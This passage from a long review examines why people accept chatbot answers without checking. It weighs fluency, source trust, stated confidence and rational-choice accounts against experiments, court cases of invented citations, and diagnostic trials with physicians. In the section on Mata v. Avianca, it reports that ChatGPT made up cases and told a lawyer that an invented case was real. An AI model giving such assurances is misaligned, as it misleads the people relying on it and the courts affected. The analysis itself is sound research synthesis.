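Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, develop a similar objection. They accept the warning about fluent answers but think that Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrongly compare a person supported by a whole society with a model on its own. People also misjudge evidence and express unwarranted confidence, and much of their reliability comes from written records, repeated experiments and critics who look for mistakes. Astronomers gain knowledge with a telescope, which doesn't perceive as they do, because they have procedures for checking what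 it shows. The important questions are therefore which task people give the model and who checks the result. This is a good objection to blaming epistemia on the model alone, but it is less reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and has no one to check the answer.

### A smooth text or a trusted machine

The review article *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that users often ask leading questions and stop when they get a fluent, coherent answer. It opens with a manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai, and sends them. The article says the translation's fluency makes checking feel almost unnecessary. But the manager has no reliable way to judge the Thai text, so its fluency can hardly be what reassures him. He must be relying on something else, such as earlier emails that caused no trouble or a general belief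 that software translates well.

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls a belief of this second kind the machine heuristic. People who use it assume that information is accurate or impartial because it comes from a machine. The heuristic is a response to the source, whereas fluency is a feature of the message, so either can occur without the other. A bare answer labeled "AI" should persuade people who follow the machine heuristic, while smooth text should persuade people who follow fluency, whoever they think wrote it.

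A model's answer has some influence even without any prose around it. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. Some then saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all now old models. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more, so their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2. The experiment doesn't establish the machine heuristic, however, because people might have responded in the same way to a bare answer from a stranger.

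In experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded people far more often than a single line stating the model's answer. This suggests that the text usually matters more than the source, which is evidence against the machine heuristic. But conversations contain arguments as well as fluent sentences, so the result isn't evidence that fluency is what persuades people.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

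*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answer from its wording. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025) and used models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. In the main experiments, 301 participants each read 40 questions with one model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

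The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which a chatbot doesn't normally display. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

They used two measures. To find the calibration error, they sorted the estimates into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

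calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band × |average confidence − share right|)

The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
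|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence separated them much better. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap, and the corresponding difference in calibration error the calibration gap. The discrimination gap was similar for all three models, at 0.14 to 0.19. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident, but people still tended to overestimate its accuracy.

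These results count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot track their own reliability. They could reply that a probability inside a model isn't an awareness of doubt. Still, the probability helped indicate which answers were wrong, and readers didn't get that information from the wording.

The choice of questions could exaggerate people's overconfidence. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63 percent of the 336 in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been 22 percentage points too confident. For PaLM 2, the selection made almost no difference (51 percent against 50), but people still overestimated its accuracy by a wide margin.

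### Longer and surer

The second experiment varied the wording while keeping the answer the same. Its 179 participants saw replies that described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and that also varied in length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

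People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than replies with no explanation. But the extra words didn't help them find the errors. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference. We would expect this result if readers were using a clue unrelated to accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may have made models sound this way. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has selected an answer, it may generate whatever text makes that answer seem likely. The experiments didn't test either hypothesis.

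Statements of confidence strongly affected trust. With all three models, people trusted "sure" answers most and "not sure" answers least. This effect can be useful if the statements are accurate. The last column of the table gives estimates for a model that sounds sure only when its confidence is high. In these estimates, both measures improved for all three models.

That column comes from a simulation, though. The researchers assigned the three levels of stated confidence evenly and afterward kept only the ratings in which the level happened to match the model's own confidence, so no participant received a full set of matched answers. They also used the same ratings to choose the cutoffs between low, medium and high, which makes the result look better than it would with new data. The discrimination score for GPT-3.5 falls from 0.694 to 0.649 when averaged over all possible cutoffs, which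 is still above the 0.589 for default explanations.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. To get an unsure answer, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model wrote that the carts might move in different directions. That bad reason, rather than the words "not sure", could have lowered a reader's confidence. In a further experiment with 81 people, the model rewrote a finished explanation to sound more or less certain. The gains were similar, with discrimination scores of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, so tone probably accounts for much of the effect.

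Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognize doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. They didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In practice they might have looked up the answer, but they couldn't during the experiment.

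A statement of confidence can also do harm if the model's estimate is poor. Sun and colleagues prompted models to state their confidence instead of reading it from their internal probabilities, and the stated confidence was much higher than the models' accuracy. When people saw this confidence along with the answer, their own overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 when they saw the answer alone. Their accuracy rose in both groups, but not significantly more in the group that saw the confidence. The confidence was a number, so people were responding to assurance that didn't come from fluent wording.

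### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A preregistered experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources in chatbot answers. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-4o in the summer of 2024.

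| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the accuracy rates for right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether or not it was right, as the fluency account predicts. But acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose slightly, a gain that counting only accepted errors would miss.

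People agreed more often with a wrong bare answer than with a right one. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. The table therefore can't show how many people Theta misled, but comparing its rows is still fair.

Sources did better than explanations because they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. They helped partly by letting people check the answers. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the clickers may simply have been more careful. Sources also raised confidence in wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.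 The links here were real and relevant. A chatbot that attached invented or irrelevant links could give the same reassurance without giving people a way to check its answers.

The experiment also provides some direct evidence on whether explanations make people feel they have less to check. When Theta's answer was right and had no links, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4 to 28.2 percent. When the answer was wrong, the share fell nearly as much, from 65.3 to 27.6 percent. People also clicked links a little less often when they had an explanation, but that difference was not statistically significant.

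Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's output included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of the consistent ones, so some readers did attend to the content despite the smooth wording, though most still accepted the contradictory explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

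In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then had them try the same questions again with follow-up prompts. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 second attempts, but only three answers changed. Some participants said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. This resembles the illusory truth effect. The repetition does provide a little evidence that an answer is correct, though, because answers that change between attempts are a warning sign.

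### Ease, length or evidence

These experiments support the claim that the form of an answer affects trust in it, but they give much less support to the narrower claim that ease of reading is the cause. A 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word reply, so if ease produced belief, people should have trusted the shortest replies most. They apparently treated length as a sign of knowledge, which is a different heuristic from ease of reading. Stated confidence is also distinct from ease, since "I am not sure" is as easy to read as "I am sure".

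Trusting longer answers isn't always a mistake, either, because a long answer can contain reasons that a reader can assess, as the people who noticed the figures for Brazil did. Steyvers and colleagues set the length through their instructions to the model, so length didn't indicate accuracy in their experiment, and most of their participants lacked the knowledge to judge the reasons. A physicist reading about the colliding carts might have gained a lot from the extra words.

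To separate these causes, researchers could write four versions of each answer, all with the same conclusion and the same stated confidence:

- A is smooth and gives three reasons in 100 words.
- B gives the same reasons in 100 words of awkward prose.
- C is smooth and fills 100 words without giving a reason.
- D is smooth and gives only the conclusion, in ten words.

| Comparison | What differs | If people trust the first version more |
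|---|---|---|
| A and B | Smoothness | Fluent wording itself increases trust |
| C and D | Length | People take length as a sign of knowledge |
| A and C | Reasons | People respond to reasons, or to the appearance of them |

Half of the conclusions would be right and half wrong. If the reasons in version A raised trust only in right answers, people would be using them as evidence. If they raised trust in wrong answers just as much, people would be responding to the mere presence of reasons. The awkward version would need correct spelling and the same facts, because mistakes are a good reason for doubt, and reading times would show whether it was harder to process. Labeling the author as either a model or a human expert would also test the machine heuristic. Researchers could test headings or a friendly tone by changing only that feature of version A. They should also let participants look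 things up and record how often they do, because the fluency account is about whether people check, which confidence ratings measure only indirectly.

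## Whether people accept answers because the model is usually right

According to the rational-choice account, people accept a model's answers unchecked mainly because the model is right often enough to make this a good policy. The other accounts imply that people would accept the answers even if the model were right less often, because the answers are ready-made, fluent or easy to continue from. Even if accepting answers unchecked is a good policy on average, that may not be why people do it.

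Shaw and Nave's first study allows a rough calculation of when it pays. People got 45.8 percent of the trick questions right alone, 71.0 percent with an accurate chatbot and 31.5 percent with a faulty one. For a chatbot that is right any share r of the time, those figures give this estimate:

accuracy with the chatbot = 71.0 × r + 31.5 × (1 − r)

This equals 45.8 when

r = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 = 0.36

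If people behaved the same way, they would score higher with the chatbot than alone whenever it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. They would score 61 if it was right 75 percent of the time and 69 if it was right 95 percent of the time.

A chatbot less accurate than its users could still help them, because they rejected 20.2 percent of its wrong answers but only 7.3 percent of its right ones. If they had copied every answer, it would have had to match their own accuracy of 45.8 percent. Even their weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lowers that threshold by about ten percentage points.

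If a chatbot were right 95 percent of the time, these people would get more questions wrong by ignoring it than by trusting it. Over 100 questions, they would accept about two wrong answers. They would also get about 23 questions wrong that the chatbot would have answered correctly, because they didn't consult it on nearly half of the questions.

The threshold is higher for people who do better alone. In Shaw and Nave's third study, the same calculation gives roughly 53 percent for the group with pay and feedback and 31 percent for the group without.

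The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however accurate the chatbot was, which is the point the accounts disagree about. It also compares using the chatbot with working alone, although the best policy was to use it and spend a few seconds checking. Finally, it leaves out the option of not answering. How harmful an error is greatly affects the threshold when people can decline to answer, but has no effect when everyone has to answer and all errors are equally harmful.

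### Film questions and wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer "I don't know". Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details rarely appear in text, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The researchers wanted bad advice because following good advice is sensible and can't show that people rely on a model too much.

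The advice came from StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model, though participants never saw its name. A blank, an "I don't know" or random typing counted as suspending judgment, while a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In Study 1a, people suspended judgment on 36 percent of questions if they had no chatbot and on 6 percent if they could consult one. The live chatbot failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recorded answers. People in that study suspended judgment on 44 percent of questions without the answers and 3 percent with them.

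The other three studies also varied the stakes. Half of the participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of this before every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
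|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Advice that nobody had requested had about the same effect as advice that people chose to see.

In Study 2 without stakes, the chatbot raised the share of wrong answers from 55 to 89 percent. About half of that increase came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other half from questions they would have got right on their own.

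In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without stakes, people working alone had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6 percent right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. With the chatbot, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10.0 percent.

### What the advice cost

To work out what people gained or lost, we need to know whether "right" means a share of all six questions or only of those a person attempted. It must be all six. Someone who declined every question would have no score on the second measure, yet the analyses of correctness leave out only one of the 2,508 people in Studies 2 to 4. The average payoff per question is therefore

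10 cents × share right − 10 cents × share wrong

where the share wrong is whatever remains after right answers and declined questions. In Study 2, people with stakes and no chatbot were right on 33.4 percent and declined 21.1 percent, which leaves 45.5 percent wrong and an average loss of 1.2 cents. With the chatbot they were right on 17.3 percent and wrong on 80.9 percent, and lost 6.4 cents. Across the three studies, people with stakes lost 0.6 to 1.2 cents per question without the chatbot and 6.0 to 6.4 cents with it.

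Under these rules, people could decline every question without losing anything, and an answer was worth giving only if it had a better than even chance of being right. Without the chatbot, people with stakes were right on 42 to 45 percent of the questions they attempted, so even they answered too readily. With the chatbot, people with stakes were right on 15 to 18 percent.

The stakes helped a little. Under the same payment rule, the groups that had the chatbot but no stakes would have lost 7.7 to 8.4 cents per question.

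Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that higher stakes would make people suspend judgment more often and that the chatbot would weaken this effect. The first prediction held clearly only in Study 3, and the second failed in all three studies. In Study 3, higher stakes raised suspension by 9 points without the chatbot and by 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. The failure of the second prediction counts against the idea that an available answer makes people insensitive to consequences. Stakes still had an effect when the chatbot was present, but suspension remained rare because it started so low.

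### A habit learned from better models

A defender of the rational-choice account can reply that people reasonably expected the chatbot to be right, because the chatbots they had used before usually were. Nobody told them that this one was different, and they got no feedback that would have shown it. In Study 2, participants who had the chatbot and money at stake felt 73.5 percent sure on average. Someone with a 73.5 percent chance of being right gains 4.7 cents on average by answering and nothing by declining. Answering was therefore the right choice given their confidence, although that confidence was mistaken.

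Results from newer models support this reply. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the study's list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong. A participant who copied GPT-5.5 would have gained 40 cents over the six questions, while the average participant with money at stake and no chatbot lost a few cents. Copying a leading model from that summer would therefore have been a good policy, although copying the model used in the experiment was a poor one.

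The recorded advice was also not always wrong. For two of the 18 answers, copying the main color (a green turtle, a white uniform) would have given an answer on the acceptable list. A participant who copied answers at random would therefore score about 11 percent, and participants with the chatbot and no stakes scored 7 to 11 percent.

People asked for advice less often when money was at stake, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. This is harder to explain as a learned expectation that the chatbot is usually right, because asking took only a click and money should not have deterred people who expected it to be right. Stakes also doubled accuracy in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice. Some people apparently doubted the chatbot but acted on their doubts only when an error could cost them money. They may also have looked up the answers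 elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record.

That fits both a person who weighs effort against reward and a cognitive miser who needs a reason to start thinking. The film experiments show convincingly that people will follow bad advice when nothing warns them about it, but can't show whether they would still follow it if they knew how often it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues list this as an open question.

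### How often current models are right

The reply depends on models being reliable, and how reliable they are depends on the measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a single answer is right and how often a model would get a whole family right four times in a row, which takes 16 right answers.

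| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Even the weakest of these models is well above the thresholds of 36 and 53 percent. Accepting the answer is usually sensible for someone with a single question and no way to check. But someone who gives a model many small tasks and checks none of the results should expect some errors, even if the model rarely fails on any one task.

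Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, so these error rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers also removed questions that people found hard. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8 percent of the original questions that remained.

The pattern of a model's errors affects what users can learn from experience as much as the number of errors does. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2 percent of single tries, and on 2.1 percent of questions it would be wrong four times out of four. Asking it the same question again would expose almost none of its errors, so getting the same answer repeatedly is a poor reason for confidence.

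Success on similar questions is also a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had only one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A user could see a model read three similar charts correctly and have no warning that it would misread the fourth.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and people did best on visual questions. Across 19 categories, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People can therefore check the kind of answer most likely to be wrong by looking quickly at the picture. By the rational-choice rule, they should check a model's count of the objects in a photograph more often than its arithmetic, and researchers could test whether they do.

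### Judging work done with a model's help

People can only learn when to trust a model if they have some idea of how well they do with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people have this knowledge in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, using 20 reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test. In their first study, 246 people had to consult GPT-4o, now an old model, at least once on every problem. They scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, so people would have done slightly better on average by copying its answers.

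Participants' confidence in an answer was only weakly related to whether it was right. Confidence averaged 82.5 out of 100 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, and the discrimination score was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

The second study doesn't support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. It included a group without AI and offered extra pay for accurate estimates.

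| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o (245 people) | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated their performance by about the same amount. AI raised scores by 3.6 points, and people's estimates of their scores rose by about as much.

Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, propose that people also mistake work done with a model for evidence of their own independent competence, which they call the LLM fallacy. Someone who uses a model to send fluent emails in a language they barely know may come to think they can write it themselves. This differs from over-reliance because it can happen even when the output is entirely correct. Kim, Yu and Yi suggest that it arises because the text reads like skilled work, comes quickly, and doesn't show how much of it the model supplied. Their paper is conceptual,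 and they state that its observations from coding, hiring and other settings are not a controlled test.

In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people estimated before starting that they would solve 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through the problems with GPT-4o, they gave the same estimate, so using the model had not raised their opinion of their unaided ability. They credited the model with the improvement, and if anything gave it too much credit, since they guessed that it would solve about 17 or 18 problems alone. They may have overestimated their assisted scores simply because they overestimated GPT-4o.

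This evidence comes from only one session, and the chatbot's contribution was obvious because it sat in a separate window. The fallacy may appear only after months of use, or with a tool that blends its suggestions into the user's own text. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no sign of it. Its 704 participants predicted how many of six final-test questions they would get right, and on average they guessed too low whether or not they had used AI. The AI-only group underestimated its score by 0.53 questions and those without AI by 0.93, but differences across the five groups were not statistically significant.

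*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI separates what people can produce from what they can do on their own. A beginner's essay used to look like a beginner's essay, which gave the writer and everyone else some evidence of skill. With a model's help it may not look like one, and then people need some other way to find out what they know. It would be wrong to say that AI strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves most, because that pattern disappeared in Fernandes and colleagues' first study.

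Of these errors, overrating the model matters most to the dispute about acceptance. People who think a model is right on nearly 90 percent of problems when it is right on 68 percent will check its answers too rarely. Overrating GPT-4o did little harm in this experiment because most people were worse at the problems than the model was. It would do more harm to someone who could get 80 percent right alone.

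### An experiment with realistic error rates

Most experiments on acceptance use a model that is wrong half the time or nearly always. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) instead used an AI whose advice was right 75 percent of the time. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8 percent of the right advice and rejected 43.8 percent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 percent of the right advice and rejected 35.4 percent of the wrong advice. Their accuracy was therefore about 62 percent with the first version and 67 percent with the second, while following all the advice would have given 75 percent. Overall, rejecting the advice introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one.

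In that experiment, people lost more by distrusting advice than by trusting it, as the calculation from Shaw and Nave's figures would suggest for a fairly reliable model. The result doesn't show why they accepted the advice they did. To find out, researchers would have to vary the model's reliability and see whether people's acceptance changes with it.

Suppose three groups answer 60 questions with help from models that are right 95, 75 and 50 percent of the time, using errors that real models have made. A right answer earns ten cents, a wrong one loses ten, and declining earns nothing. For two cents, participants can press a button that reveals the correct answer. The average earnings per question would be:

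| Model is right | Accept unchecked | Pay for the check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 9 cents | 8 cents |
| 75% of the time | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| 50% of the time | 0 cents | 8 cents |

People who understand the odds should accept answers unchecked in the first group and press the button in the other two. The researchers would tell half of each group how reliable its model was. The other half would have to learn it from feedback after each question.

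The button makes checking far easier than it is in life, but it records whether people decide to check. In most experiments, researchers have to guess this from the final answer. The design would also need a way to identify people who already agreed with the model. The usual method is to collect an answer before showing the advice, but this might make people think harder than they normally would. It seems better here to compare people who see the advice with a similar group who don't, an alternative described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

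If the informed groups pressed the button only when checking was worthwhile, that would be strong evidence for the rational-choice account. If people who knew that the model was wrong half the time still accepted its answers as readily as the 95 percent group, its usual accuracy couldn't be their reason. The uninformed groups would test the reply about habit. If that reply is right, people who had learned to trust chatbots elsewhere should all accept most answers at first, and those with the worse models should check more as errors accumulated.

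## What unchecked answers do in courts, clinics and offices

In the experiments on film questions and reasoning puzzles, a wrong answer cost participants a few cents at most. Errors in paid work and medical care can do far more harm, often to someone other than the person who accepted the answer.

### Invented cases in court

Courts keep unusually good records of such errors because opponents and judges look up the cases that a filing cites. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the researcher Damien Charlotin collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material a model made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. He had identified 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).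 A British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. When the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the passenger, used ChatGPT to look for precedents because his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. The resulting filing cited and quoted from at least six decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading any of them. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to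 each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them both for failing to check the cases and for continuing to defend them after they were questioned.

Castel's order records that Schwartz believed ChatGPT could not make up cases. When he asked whether one of the cases it had given him was real, ChatGPT said yes. His belief fits the version of the rational-choice account in which people act on a mistaken estimate of the model's accuracy. His question fits the systems-theory account, since the reply let the work continue without anyone checking the case. The fluency account fits less well, because Castel described the legal analysis in one of the invented opinions as gibberish. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and people trusted colleagues in this way long before chatbots.

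New cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by November 23. He largely credits better models and tools, but delays in recording may explain some of the fall. His total rose by 879 between May 17 and November 23, while the quarterly figures account for only about 700 cases in that period. He therefore seems to have added nearly 200 cases from before May 17, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

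Newer models are also not always better at this task. The researchers behind *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) prompted several models to write documents like those that courts had flagged, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented or misnamed 6.57 percent of its cases, a higher rate than the version of GPT-4o from August 2024. If every citation carries that risk independently, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one bad one is

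1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ = 0.74

Lawyers have cited lack of time as a reason for not checking. But suppose that looking up 20 citations takes an hour, and that courts catch one bad brief in five and fine its author $5,000. Skipping the check would then cost an average of $740 in fines, and the client might also lose the case. Most lawyers who know the error rate would be better off checking. The rational-choice account can explain why lawyers skip the check only if they think the model is much more accurate than it is, or expect hardly anyone to notice its errors.

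Ignorance was a more convincing explanation for fabricated citations in 2023 than it is now. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a more recent case in which a federal judge found fictitious citations and holdings in three filings by the same attorney. The judge barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 toward the other side's legal costs. Three filings suggest a habit more than a single lapse, which fits the dual-process account. But a lawyer who thought newer models no longer invented cases might have done the same.

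### Doctors who get wrong advice

Trials with doctors can measure the effects of bad advice because the researchers control the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

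The group that received planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9 percent, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each of them. The trial compared bad advice only with good advice. It had no group working without the model, so it does not show whether doctors who received the errors did worse than they would have alone.

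In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the errors were a model's own. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, 46 physicians gave an answer, saw the answer and sources from an assistant called CORA, and could then change their minds. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a modest open model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts also reveal how often each side was right over the 736 decisions:

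| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

If the physicians had copied every answer from CORA, they would have been right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 percent, more than they got right using their own judgment. They rejected CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Overall, under-reliance led to more errors than over-reliance, though one error can harm a patient more than several others combined.

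The physicians also judged whether at least one of CORA's sources supported its answer. When their initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a safety risk. Yet apparent support was usually a good clue. In the 144 cases where a physician saw support and only one of the two was right, CORA was right 121 times. The rational-choice account predicts that people will trust a clue that usually works. Here, that trust led some doctors to give up correct answers in the minority of cases where CORA was wrong. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may also have read the sources more generously.

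Some doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens using 260 voice consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, doctors had an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. With the assistant, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent without it. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8 percent of consultations. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctors its suggestions, and their first diagnoses still matched its wrong suggestions 38.8 percent of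 the time. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish whether the assistant caused any over-reliance.

The patients in all these studies were fictional, but a trial in Kenya covered 9,691 real patients at 16 primary care clinics. Its tool checked each note as the clinician typed it and flagged possible problems, which the clinician could ignore. The medical reference service epocrates reports that notes, diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. A tool that comments on a doctor's own plan leaves the first judgment to the doctor, so there is less room for over-reliance than when a chatbot supplies the diagnosis.

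### Patients who ask a chatbot first

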